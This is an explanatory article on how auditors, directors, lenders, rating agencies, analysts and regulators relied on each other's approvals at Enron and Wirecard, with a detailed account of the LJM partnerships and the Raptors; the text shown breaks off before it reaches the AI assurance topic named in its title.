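# How Financial Gatekeepers Relied on One Another at Enron and Wirecard, and What It Means for AI Assurance

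## How the outside checks on a company are meant to work together

A company that sells shares or bonds to the public has to publish accounts, but investors cannot inspect the books behind them. Several other parties do some of the checking for them. An outside auditor examines the accounts, and a board of directors oversees the managers. Banks and rating agencies judge whether the company can repay its debts, stock analysts judge what its shares are worth, and a securities regulator polices its disclosures. The arrangement assumes that these checks are at least partly separate, so that one party may catch what another has missed. At Enron in the United States and Wirecard in Germany, many of these parties instead treated another party's approval as the real check.

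Enron, a Houston company that grew out of the natural gas pipeline business, drew most of its revenue from wholesale energy trading by 2001. When it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, it was the largest company ever to do so in the United States, according to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff report on the parties that should have monitored the company. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and shareholders lost billions of dollars. Enron's accounts had overstated its earnings and cash flow and left out debt. The Senate staff estimated that the loans Enron had allegedly disguised as commodity trades came to $7 billion to $8 billion. Weeks before the bankruptcy, the company cut about $500 million from the profits it had reported over four years.

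Wirecard began in Munich in 1999 and processed debit and credit card payments in Europe, Asia and America. It joined the DAX, Germany's top share index, in 2018 and became insolvent in June 2020, when it acknowledged that €1.9 billion was missing (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, study for the European Parliament, 2020). *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion. Prosecutors say that managers booked invented revenue for years, mostly through three partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that supposedly handled card payments for Wirecard. In September 2026 the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial said the court had found no sign that this business existed (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*). The former chief executive, Markus Braun, maintains his innocence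 and says the business was real and others diverted the profits. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wirecard*, 2026).

### What makes a party a gatekeeper

Legal scholars call such checkers gatekeepers. In *Gatekeepers*, the law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit or chiefly profit from, but might have prevented. He used the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant who refuses to sign the accounts can hold up a sale of shares but cannot punish the seller.

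A broader definition of "gatekeeper" also includes independent directors and public regulators. Under this definition, a gatekeeper is an outside or independent party whose approval a company needs and who can withhold it on finding misconduct. Some gatekeepers have a stronger veto than others. A public company in the United States must have its accounts audited, but it can operate for years despite a stock analyst's "sell" recommendation, with a somewhat lower share price.

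Kraakman's veto explains how a gatekeeper can stop a fraud, but not why investors believe a gatekeeper's approval. The usual source on that question is John Coffee's *Gatekeepers* (2006), which counts auditors, attorneys, securities analysts and credit rating agencies as gatekeepers. *Gatekeeper Failures*, Fox's (2008) review of the book, explains how gatekeepers earn that trust. A gatekeeper deals with many companies over many years. By vouching only for statements it reasonably believes, it builds up what Coffee calls reputational capital, and each new approval puts that capital at risk again. Investors have little reason to trust a company's own assurance that its accounts are right, since a dishonest company would give the same one. An auditor's assurance is more credible because the auditor could lose its standing with every other client if the assurance were false. In an interview with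 Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee said that an auditor once had to be irrational to risk its name for a client that brought in less than one percent of its revenue.

The argument holds only while no single client is worth the risk, and Coffee thought that this had changed. He said in the same interview that auditors had come to use the audit as a way to sell consulting, so one client could bring in far more. In *Understanding Enron*, he added that during the 1990s the expected losses from going along with managers' misbehaviour fell while the expected gains rose. Fox points out that shareholders are too scattered to choose gatekeepers, so managers choose and dismiss most of them. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the moral responsibility of such firms, starts from the fact that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist primarily to sell services for a fee, not specifically to detect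 misconduct.

All of this concerns motive, but a gatekeeper with no wish to please anybody may still skip a check because it believes somebody else has already done it. This can also be a gatekeeper failure under Fox's definition, which is vouching for a statement that the gatekeeper knows, or could know through reasonable effort, to be false or misleading.

That possibility arises only where there are several gatekeepers, but much of the early theory dealt with only one, or with several who could each stop a fraud alone. Tuch, in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, objected that most business transactions involve several gatekeepers and that their power to deter fraud may be interdependent. Splitting the work leaves gaps, and Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, added that some wrongdoing may not make any gatekeeper suspicious until they pool their information or combine their expertise.

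### What each party examines

Directors work part-time. They set the company's direction, oversee its managers for the shareholders and, in the United States, sign the annual report. They do not keep or test the books, and most of what they know about the company comes from managers and advisers. Coffee wrote that boards are "prisoners of their gatekeepers", meaning that a board can do no better than its professional advisers. In a German company of Wirecard's type, a management board runs the business and a separate supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives.

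A lender judges whether it will be repaid by looking at the borrower's cash flow, other debts and collateral, normally starting from the audited accounts. A large lender can often demand information that ordinary investors never see, but it has no general duty to share it. Good collateral also gives a lender less reason to ask about the rest of the business.

Rating agencies grade the chance that a company will repay its debts over the long term. They work largely from public filings and conversations with managers, and they do not audit this information. Their grades carry unusual weight because many US federal and state rules use them to decide which investments money market funds, state pension funds and insurers may hold. A pension fund that buys a bond for its grade may be relying on the agency partly because of these rules.

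A stock analyst forecasts a company's earnings and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell its shares. Analysts base their forecasts on the company's published accounts. They may question the accounting, but they have no right to see the invoices that support it. Many work for investment banks that want the company as a client.

The US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets disclosure rules, reviews some filings and takes violators to court. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, SEC staff completed a full or financial-statement review of 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports in fiscal year 2001, about 16 percent, and about 53 percent of public companies had gone three years without any review of their annual reports. One staff member called the review a "desk audit", in which the reviewer checked whether the document was complete, clear and consistent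 with other available information. A routine review was not meant to catch a company lying about its revenue, and might well miss it.

In Wirecard's time, Germany divided the regulator's work between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body with a public mandate, examined suspect accounts first, and BaFin, the market supervisor, was the second stage. Langenbucher and colleagues count five lines of defence in the German system: the company's internal controls, its supervisory board, the external auditor, the bodies that oversee financial reporting and auditing, and BaFin.

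The five lines, or six parties, provide less checking than their number suggests, because directors, lenders, rating agencies, analysts and regulators all ordinarily begin with the company's accounts. Of the outside parties, only the auditor has the regular job of comparing those accounts with the supporting evidence.

### What an audit opinion promises

Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor gathers evidence about them and gives an opinion. Companies want an unqualified opinion, a statement without reservations that the accounts give a fair picture under the applicable accounting rules. It offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. The auditor does not vouch for the company's prospects or its managers' character, or certify that every recorded transaction took place.

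Auditors cannot check every transaction in a large company, so they test a sample, choosing notable or representative ones. Suppose that 200 of a company's 100,000 invoices are false and an auditor draws 100 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the false ones is about 82 percent (0.998 to the power of 100). Real auditors improve on this by picking out large or odd items, and a fraud big enough to matter to the accounts usually requires some large items. Even then, the check on an invoice is only as reliable as the papers that support it, so auditors also seek external confirmation, which is evidence that comes directly from a third party, such as a bank, rather than through the audited company. A full forensic investigation, in which accountants search specifically for deceit, generally begins only when there is already evidence of fraud.

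US auditors must make some effort to detect fraud, and must report what they find to the board and, if the board does not deal with it, to the SEC. Auditors and the people who read their reports disagree about how far that duty extends. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs cited a 2001 survey in which 71 percent of investors, but only 41 percent of auditors, believed that auditors serve as "public watchdogs". Many investors were therefore relying on auditors for a service that most auditors did not believe they were providing.

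*How Strategic Vagueness Helps Gatekeepers Offer Guidance Without Being Gamed* (2025) reports that auditors accept more than 99 percent of public companies' financial statements. Auditors may accept so many because they get problems corrected beforehand. In the model behind the article, the auditor gives hints that move the manager's figures towards her own view without revealing the most she would tolerate, and the final version is then always acceptable. If that is even part of the explanation, much of the useful checking happens in private before anyone signs. An outsider who sees only the signature cannot tell whether the auditor forced large corrections, found nothing to correct or never pushed for any changes.

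### Why some reliance is necessary, and four forms it takes

Reliance means accepting another party's conclusion instead of checking for oneself. Without it, every bank, agency and regulator would have to repeat the audit, and the company would spend its time opening its books to each of them. Langenbucher and colleagues argue that trying to stop every fraud would likewise cost businesses too much and stifle the raising of capital.

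At hearings in 1933 on what became the Securities Act, several US senators suggested that government auditors should inspect public companies' accounts. Accountants and others replied that the market was too large and complex, and Congress left the job to private firms. The SEC, which Congress created the following year, has relied on those firms ever since to establish whether accounts follow the rules. It could hardly have checked all the accounts itself with the staff it had. In 2002 the division that reviews filings employed about 107 accountants and 144 lawyers for more than 17,000 companies. The SEC is also supposed to make sure that the other watchdogs do their jobs, so it depends on some of the parties it supervises. The law also lets directors rely on experts, within limits.

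What matters, then, is how a party relies. Take an invented company that stores frozen food and claims to own forty warehouses.

Informed reliance means knowing what the other party checked and when to stop relying on it. For example, a bank might learn that the auditor visited twelve of a company's forty warehouses and looked up the other twenty-eight in the land register. The bank could accept that work for thirty-eight of them and send its own surveyor to the two that secure its loan. If it sees a red flag, such as a warehouse with no electricity bill, it should look for itself.

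Under blind reliance, the bank sees the auditor's signature and lends without asking whether anyone has visited a warehouse. The auditor may have done excellent work, and the loan would then be sound, but the bank has no way to know.

Circular reliance occurs when one party's approval depends on another's, which in turn depends, directly or through others, on the first's. Suppose an auditor accepts the value of a company's warehouses because a respected bank has lent against them, and the bank lent because it expected the auditor to accept that value. Each can cite the other's reputation, but neither has any evidence about the warehouses themselves.

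In a mandate gap, every party believes that a task belongs to another, so nobody does it. The auditor assumes that the insurer's inspectors confirm that the warehouses exist. The insurer inspects only after a claim and assumes that the auditor has counted them, so both rely on an approval that nobody has given.

One form of reliance can turn into another. A chain of blind reliance becomes circular when it leads back to where it started, and the parties may not notice because each sees only the approval next to its own. They can discover the loop by asking what the other party actually checked. For example, a bank that asks the auditor this would learn that the auditor had relied on the bank's own loan as evidence.

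## Enron's deals with its own finance chief: approvals that rested on each other

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did nearly all their business with Enron. Between June 1999 and June 2001 they made more than 20 deals with the company. These were related-party transactions, meaning deals between a company and someone who has influence over it. Fastow owed the best price to both sides, to Enron as its finance chief and to his investors as their manager. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a firm that traded with the company unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would do no harm. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, made that finding for Fastow, and the board ratified it, trusting that other people would check the deals.

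Two investigations reconstructed how those checks operated. Enron's board commissioned one in October 2001, and its results appear in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually called the Powers report. Baird and Picker (2002) include the report's chapter on oversight in *Enron*, a set of law school readings. Five months after the Powers report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had used subpoenas, published *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

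### Why a Raptor "hedge" moved no risk

Enron held many investments whose changes in market value it recorded as profit or loss. In March 1998, for example, it paid $10 million for shares in an internet provider, Rhythms NetConnections, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron had already counted the increase as earnings, so it would have to record a fall in the share price as a loss. It could not sell the shares before the end of 1999.

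Companies normally protect themselves against a fall in an investment's value with a hedge, a contract in which an outsider takes a fee and agrees to bear the loss. According to Powers and colleagues, an outsider would have charged a prohibitive price to cover so large a holding in Rhythms, if one had agreed at all. Enron therefore made the contract with a special purpose entity, a company or partnership set up for one narrow job. Accounting rules let Enron treat such an entity as an outsider, and keep its debts off Enron's balance sheet, if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million of assets thus needed only $3 million of independent money.

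In 2000 Enron extended the idea to a larger group of investments through four vehicles called Raptors. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor as the supposedly independent owner. Enron supplied nearly everything else, mostly its own shares or contracts for them, and in return the Raptor promised to cover Enron's losses on certain investments. But before the hedging could start, LJM2 had to get its money back with a large profit. Each Raptor paid LJM2 about $40 million within six months and then had little left except claims on Enron's stock.

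Suppose one of the investments fell from $100 million to $60 million. The Raptor then owed Enron $40 million, and Enron could report a gain that cancelled the loss. But the Raptor could pay only with the shares that Enron had given it, so Enron's shareholders still bore the loss. If Enron's share price fell at the same time, the Raptor could not pay even with those shares.

Enron's share price did fall, and by March 2001 two of the Raptors were about $500 million short. Enron avoided reporting the shortfall by giving them more than $800 million of contracts for its own stock, apparently without telling the board. It ended the Raptors that September. In October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, most of which corrected accounting errors. Powers and colleagues calculated that the Raptors had supplied more than 80 percent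 of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000.

Most of the controls on Fastow's partnerships were meant to get Enron a fair price. They were of little use in the Raptor deals, where it was not clear that Enron was buying or selling anything.

### Andersen wanted the board's approval, and the board counted on Andersen's

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, heard about the plan before the board did. On 28 May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, of the firm's professional standards group, emailed David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account. He wrote that, accounting aside, a venture run by Fastow, the finance chief, was "terrible from a business point of view", and he asked why any director would approve it. Duncan replied on 1 June that he could not agree more. He had already told Fastow that Andersen would accept such a venture only if the chief executive, the general counsel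 and the board discussed and approved it. Enron's rules required only the chief executive's decision, so the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations thought the idea of asking the board may have come from Andersen.

Duncan thought the plan was a bad idea but had agreed to go along with it if the board approved. The condition seemed reasonable, since directors are the right people to judge a conflict of interest. But as far as the directors could later recall, Duncan asked for their approval without telling them what he and Neuhausen thought of the plan.

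The board approved LJM1 and the Rhythms hedge on 28 June 1999, at a special meeting held by telephone. Directors had received the papers three days earlier. The Finance Committee normally reviewed such proposals first, but it had not reviewed this one. In the same hour, the board also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a Middle Eastern power plant.

Directors told the Senate investigators that they had moved quickly partly because an outside accounting firm had judged the price fair. PricewaterhouseCoopers did write such an opinion, but it delivered the final version on 17 August, when the deal was already complete. According to Baird and Picker's account of the same meeting, the board understood only that Enron would receive an opinion, so the directors had relied on one that did not yet exist. They had also told Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president,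 to represent the company if the terms changed. LJM1's payment then rose from $50 million to $64 million, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told either man.

LJM2, a much larger fund, came before the Finance Committee on 11 October 1999. The minutes list "the review by Arthur Andersen LLP" among the committee's considerations, although nobody from Andersen seems to have attended. Several directors said afterwards that they had expected Andersen to review the deals as a safeguard. The committee received the same assurance in May 2000, when managers presented the first Raptor with a short list of its risks. The first risk was "accounting scrutiny", and the answer printed beside it was that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the transaction.

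Andersen's acceptance therefore depended on the board's approval, which depended partly on Andersen's review. This reliance was circular, but not purely so, because the two were mostly considering different questions. Andersen left the board to decide whether a finance chief should run such a fund, and the board left the accounting to Andersen, as Powers and Troubh thought the board was entitled to do. Andersen also did real work, including advising on how to structure the deals.

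Neither Duncan nor the directors took on the question of whether each deal made business sense for Enron on fair terms. Duncan could suppose that the board's approval covered this, and the directors could suppose that Andersen's review did. Enron's public filings, which Andersen reviewed, stated that the terms were as good as an unrelated party would have offered. Powers and colleagues concluded that this statement apparently had no factual basis.

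Andersen was also reviewing structures it had helped build. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM partnerships and on Chewco, an earlier partnership managed by one of Fastow's subordinates. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $52 million, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Most directors saw Andersen's dual role as an advantage. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the Audit Committee, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Enron benefited from having Andersen help design its most complex transactions from the start. Only one director, Lord Wakeham, said he had worried that the firm might be too close to Enron's managers.

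### What the signatures covered

The board's main safeguard was to have Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, review and approve every deal between Enron and LJM2. In October 2000 Fastow told the Finance Committee that Skilling also approved every deal.

All three described much smaller jobs to the investigators, according to the chapter in Baird and Picker. Causey said his main role was to check that the right people in Enron's business units had signed. Buy saw his role as mainly evaluating Enron's risk. Skilling said he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed. Neither Causey nor Buy had a procedure for finding all the LJM deals. Some deals apparently never reached them, including repurchases of assets Enron had earlier sold to the partnerships.

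So Skilling relied on Causey and Buy, and Causey relied on the business units. The board had assumed that the units would bargain hard because their own results depended on the price. Yet in at least 13 deals with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported directly or indirectly to Fastow. Enron's first protection against Fastow in those deals was his own subordinates, and the officers above them signed without examining the terms themselves.

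Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, was one of these subordinates. In March 2000 he took his complaint to Skilling. According to his notes for the meeting, he was negotiating with his own boss, felt pressure to accept a deal he believed was bad for shareholders, and thought that resisting affected people's bonuses. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. The investigators knew of no action that Skilling took, and McMahon soon moved to another post at Enron. His successor as treasurer, Ben Glisan, also reported to Fastow and designed the first Raptor.

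Enron had a special form for these transactions, the LJM deal approval sheet. The boxes confirming that staff had followed various controls were pre-checked, and officers were supposed to certify them by signing. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and an officer could truthfully answer no if Enron had never asked one. The form did not require evidence that Enron had looked for another buyer.

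Even this form was often incomplete. The investigators could not find sheets for some deals, and other sheets lacked required signatures, often Skilling's. Some deals closed before anyone had finished the paperwork. Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, tried several times to get Skilling to sign. In March 2001 he wrote to Buy and Causey that the company needed a more rigorous test of whether the deals were fair and a more active search for other buyers.

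Only one check was substantive. When Enron sold LJM2 a stake in an asset it had recently acquired, Buy and an assistant compared the sale price with what Enron had paid. Those prices did not seem to be the problem.

Skilling later testified that he had no duty to approve the deals and did not recall Fastow telling the committee otherwise, though the minutes list Skilling as present. Whichever account is right, the directors heard from Fastow himself how well Enron was supervising him, and they did not ask to see any of the sheets that Skilling was supposed to be signing.

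### What the lawyers had read the memorandum for

LJM2 raised money from outside investors through an offering memorandum, a document that describes a fund to potential investors. Managers told the Finance Committee that Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, had reviewed the memorandum, according to testimony by the committee's chairman, Herbert Winokur. The directors relied on the firm to alert them to any problem and took its silence to mean there was none. No director could remember reading the document. One of them, Robert Belfer, received a copy in the mail as a potential investor and threw it away unread.

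A director who had read the memorandum would have found two more Enron employees, Glisan and Michael Kopper, among the people running the fund. Both worked for Fastow, and neither had the permission that the code of conduct required. Glisan later claimed that his inclusion was a mistake. The memorandum also advertised Fastow's access to inside information about Enron's assets as a reason to expect superior returns. The board had accepted that Fastow's knowledge of the assets might save Enron time and money, but he was offering the same knowledge to investors on the other side of the deals.

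Vinson & Elkins and Enron's own lawyers had both reviewed drafts. According to Powers and colleagues, both groups concentrated on making sure that the offer did not appear to come from Enron. That is a proper question for a lawyer, but it has little to do with whether the fund endangered Enron's shareholders. The directors could have learned this by asking the firm what it had looked for.

The directors relied on Vinson & Elkins again in October 2001. In August, an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, had written to Lay warning of accounting scandals and singling out the Raptors. She wrote that many accountants, including Andersen's, had approved the accounting, but that their approval would not protect Enron if the deals became public. Vinson & Elkins, which had advised on many of the transactions, told the board that its preliminary investigation had found nothing worth pursuing. The outside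 directors did not see the letter or ask who had written it, and by their account they heard no mention of the Raptors.

### Ten minutes a year, and a pay review that nobody did

The Audit Committee was supposed to review the LJM deals once a year. In February 2000 it received a single sheet that listed eight deals, although there had been ten, and gave each a name, a rough value and a description of ten words or less. In February 2001 it received two pages with twelve entries. Causey presented the list both times. The reviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes according to the Powers report and 15 to 30 minutes according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Either was too short for the members to examine the terms, and they never asked for an approval sheet, though most were only a few pages long.

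Causey was a poor person to rely on, because his accounting department was closely involved in creating the transactions. By his own account, he had mostly checked for signatures, yet he told the committee that the process was working effectively and that the deals were at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated parties would accept.

In October 2000 the Finance Committee decided to review the deals every quarter. It did so once, in February 2001. When no report arrived for the May meeting, Winokur assumed there had been no deals. In August he heard that Fastow had sold his interest in the partnerships and concluded that no more reviews were necessary. He did not ask who had bought it. The buyer was Kopper, who had worked for Fastow until that summer.

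The committee also knew enough about Fastow's partnerships to wonder what he was earning from them. In May 2000 he told the committee that LJM2 had brought Enron more than $2 billion in cash flow within six months, that he spent about three hours a week on LJM matters, and that the projected return on LJM2's investments was about 18 percent. That October he showed LJM2's investors a projection of 51 percent. Some of the increase may have come from later deals, especially the Raptors, but Baird and Picker include the finding that nothing indicates he ever corrected the figure he had given the committee.

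Responsibility for checking Fastow's pay from the partnerships was unclear. Many directors assumed that Skilling, as Fastow's supervisor, was doing it. Skilling said he had seen only a handwritten page from Fastow, which showed that Fastow had a larger financial stake in Enron than in the partnerships. In October 2000 the Finance Committee assigned the job to the Compensation Committee. Its chairman, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked Enron's compensation officer for the outside income of all the top executives. He did not name Fastow, because he did not want to start gossip. When he received no figures, he did not pursue the matter.

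A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million from the partnerships. LeMaistre and another director, John Duncan (not the Andersen partner), then telephoned Fastow, who said he had received $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. Enron put Fastow on leave the next day.

Some witnesses told the investigators that asking Fastow directly about his pay from the partnerships would have been intrusive, or might have compromised the partnerships' independence from Enron. Powers and Troubh disagreed, and thought the board could properly have asked for his partnership tax return. The tax papers they saw showed his capital in the partnerships growing by more than $31 million over 1999 and 2000, so the return could have shown the directors that they were wrong to think his compensation was "modest".

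### A week in February 2001

On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. An email that one of them wrote the next day, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published, described a long discussion of LJM. The partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he was earning, the size of the deals relative to Enron's income, and how the company disclosed them. They also discussed the board's views on the deals and whether Andersen had tested them enough to understand their economics. They decided to keep Enron as a client. According to disclosures that Baird and Picker describe, they also agreed to suggest that Enron set up a special board committee to judge the fairness of the deals, or add other controls such as competitive bidding.

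David Duncan and Thomas Bauer, who had both been at that meeting, attended Enron's Audit Committee meeting on 12 February. Duncan reported that the audit had identified no material weaknesses and that Andersen's opinion on the company's internal controls would be unqualified. Causey also went through the LJM controls and deals. Committee members said they then met the Andersen partners without Enron's managers and asked whether they had any concerns. The minutes contain no mention of the previous week's doubts or of a special committee, and none of the members the investigators interviewed could remember hearing of either.

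This is strong evidence, but it comes mostly from minutes and from the memories of directors who had reason to prefer this version. Andersen did not let its staff speak to the Powers committee, and Duncan did not make himself available to the Senate.

Andersen's written slides that day did list related-party transactions among five areas deserving attention and mentioned "scrutiny risk", though they added that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures. Two years earlier, according to a letter from Bauer's lawyer, Duncan had told the committee that some of Enron's accounting was pushing the limits. Jaedicke did not recall that phrase, and testified that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, the usual answer was "one of comfort".

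Andersen could later defend itself by pointing to the slides on which it had rated Enron's accounting practices as high risk, and the directors could point to the clean opinions. Andersen's internal risk analyses were less ambiguous, and in 1999 and 2000 they had put Enron in the "maximum" risk category. Any committee would have found it hard to feel reassured if Andersen had plainly told it that 14 partners had just debated whether to drop the company.

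### How much the board could have known

All 13 directors whom the Senate staff interviewed denied that the board had failed in its duties. They said they had reasonably relied on Enron's managers, on Andersen and on Vinson & Elkins. Winokur called a director's work a part-time job and argued that it was unfair to criticise the board for problems that others had concealed from it.

Managers had concealed a good deal from the committees. They left asset repurchases off the lists they provided. In February 2001 they also did not disclose that two Raptors already owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, although Causey and Buy received a daily report with the figure. Powers and Troubh accepted that the board could not have acted on facts it never received, but faulted it for barely examining the information it had.

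Andersen rejected the Powers report on the day it appeared. In CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), C.E. Andrews, one of the firm's managing partners, called it "nothing more than a self-review" that protected Enron's leaders and board by shifting blame to others. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Winokur, one of the Powers committee's three members, had chaired the Finance Committee while it was approving the deals. Representative John Dingell raised the same concern three days later at a hearing on the report, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). Representative Billy Tauzin noted that the Powers committee could not compel testimony or documents.

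But Winokur took no part in the passages that judged the board. Powers and Troubh, who had both joined the board only after the scandal broke, wrote those passages and concluded that the board had failed in its oversight duties. Andersen also contributed to the gaps in the evidence by showing the committee only some of its working papers.

The Senate subcommittee is a better test of Andrews's complaint, because it had subpoena power and no ties to Enron's board. It was harder on the directors than Powers and Troubh had been, which suggests that their report may have been somewhat gentle with the board. But it did not clear Andersen, which it described as voicing many misgivings in private while going along with Enron's high-risk accounting.

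The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations responded to the directors' defence by saying that the board had known enough to ask questions. When the Finance Committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, the corporate secretary noted that it "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". A hedge has to transfer economic risk, so by this description the Raptor was not one. In April 2001 Winokur asked for a chart of what Enron might owe if its share price fell. The chart showed that if the price fell from about $60 to $40 and the vehicles' own assets became worthless, Enron could have to produce about 35 million shares for three of the Raptors. Winokur replied that the company had pledged forward contracts on its stock, not the stock itself. The subcommittee thought this made no difference, because the Raptors had a claim on Enron's shares either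 way.

The same chart mentioned the March 2001 restructuring that directors said nobody had told them about. The list of deals they received in February named four Raptors, but they maintained that they knew of only three. Powers and Troubh had excused the board for missing the third Raptor, partly because the list gave few details and the directors had reason to think this Raptor was much like the first. The Senate investigators thought the directors should have asked.

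The subcommittee had the advantage of hindsight, but its case does not require every director in the room to have understood the point, which a secretary's note does not prove. The directors knew that Fastow was on both sides of these deals, and managers had told them that accounting scrutiny was the first risk of the Raptors. In response to these red flags, the directors were offered assurances from Causey and Andersen, which they could have tested with a telephone call. Jaedicke, who chaired the Audit Committee for more than ten years, rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings, and the other committee members whom the Senate staff interviewed had never done so.

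## Enron's lenders, rating agencies, analysts and regulator: judgements built on audited accounts

Few people outside Enron saw the LJM approval sheets or the Raptor contracts. Rating agencies, stock analysts, the SEC and most lenders formed their views of the company largely from its published accounts, which carried Andersen's unqualified opinion. These views were derived judgements, meaning opinions that look independent of one another but take their main facts from the same source.

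A derived judgement can be useful. A rating agency may be better than an auditor at working out whether a company with $10 billion of debt can repay it. But the agency's opinion is not evidence that the debt is $10 billion, and two other agencies agreeing with it doesn't add any if they started from the same figure.

Suppose one company in ten has false accounts, and a checker who examines the underlying records catches false accounts half the time and never objects to true ones. If four such checkers work separately and all approve a company, the chance that its accounts are false drops from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent. If only the auditor examines the records and the other three rely on the audited accounts, the chance is about 5 percent, the same as with the auditor's approval alone.

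### What the rating agencies left to others

In March 2000 the three main US rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, all rated Enron three steps above "junk". Enron's trading business could not run without an investment-grade rating, so the agencies had a lot of power over the company. They also had better access than other outsiders. An SEC rule of 2000 stopped companies from giving important information only to favoured analysts, but it exempted rating agencies.

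The rating agencies made little use of either advantage. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, they asked Enron how much of its profit came from trading, a figure that a Moody's official called "fundamental" to judging its credit. Enron replied that it did not have that kind of detail. The agencies accepted this answer without mentioning that they could withdraw the rating.

Ronald Barone, a managing director at S&P, told the Senate in March 2002 that "we rely on the audited financial statements". He said his analysts were not forensic accountants and could not issue subpoenas. He also said S&P relied on what senior managers told it, because honesty was in a company's own interest. Senator Fred Thompson pointed out that executives might see more advantage in playing down bad news.

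Barone was right that a rating agency cannot repeat an audit, but his analysts could have read Enron's proxy statement, the public document sent to shareholders before they vote. Note 16 to the 2000 accounts described deals with partnerships run by an unnamed "senior officer". S&P's analysts assumed that the note referred to other entities, whose debt S&P had rated, and did not check. The proxy statement named LJM2 and identified Fastow as its general partner. The analysts had not read it, yet Barone testified that Enron had misled S&P by failing to provide information about the LJM partnerships. Analysts at Moody's and Fitch said they had not fully understood the note either. They were concerned only with the deals' effect on cash flow, which they believed Enron had disclosed elsewhere.

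Enron was manipulating its cash flow, among other figures. The SEC later alleged that Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer who had complained to Skilling about Fastow, made misleading statements to the rating agencies about cash flow. The agencies were therefore partly victims. S&P did make its own adjustment to the accounts, adding between $2 billion and $4 billion of debt-like obligations to Enron's reported debt when it worked out the rating.

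The agencies' behaviour in the autumn of 2001 is harder to excuse, because by then they had many warning signs. On 2 November, with Fastow gone and the SEC investigating, Barone said on a public conference call that S&P had "a great deal of confidence there are no more surprises to come". His confidence came from talking to Enron's managers, who had said they did not know what else might emerge. On 19 November Enron disclosed that S&P's downgrade ten days earlier had made a $690 million debt payable on demand. No agency had known about the clause that triggered this, or asked whether Enron had any such clauses beyond those the agency had seen.

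All three agencies kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November, four days before the bankruptcy. They said they had kept it there since early November only because another energy company, Dynegy, was planning to take Enron over. During those weeks Moody's warned that it might cut the rating to junk because the merger terms made it too easy for Dynegy and the financing banks to withdraw. Dynegy and the banks changed the terms in response, but no agency had threatened a downgrade to obtain the trading figures.

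Steven Schwarcz, a law professor, told the Senate that the rating agencies' good record showed that concern for their reputation was enough to keep them careful. The committee's staff answered that most companies are honest, so an agency that never questions companies' accounts will usually be right. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an agency would notice a dishonest company.

### Fifteen analysts and a few doubters

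On 17 October 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships. At the time, all 15 analysts who covered Enron at major firms recommended buying the shares. Three weeks later Enron announced that it would correct more than four years of accounts, and ten of the analysts still recommended buying. By then the share price had fallen from $84 in January to $8.41.

Curt Launer of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB) wrote in a report on 19 October that the LJM partnerships had been "subject to appropriate scrutiny by Enron's board, outside auditors and outside legal counsel". He counted these as three approvals, but the board and Andersen had each relied on the other, and the lawyers had been looking for something else. By relying on all three, Launer gave investors a fourth approval but no new information about the deals.

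The shared accounts cannot fully explain these judgements, because other people read the same accounts and reached the opposite conclusion. James Chanos, who ran an investment firm, began betting against Enron's shares in November 2000. In May 2001 Off Wall Street, an independent research firm, valued the shares at about half their market price. The firm had noticed, among other things, that a sale of unused optical cable to a related party had added 4 cents a share to one quarter's earnings, enough to beat the forecasts.

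These doubters treated what was missing from the accounts as a reason to stay away. Their task was also easier than proving fraud, because they only had to believe that the shares were too expensive. Howard Schilit, another independent analyst, told the Senate that he had listed three pages of warnings after an hour with Enron's filings, but this was in February 2002, when he already knew that Enron had collapsed.

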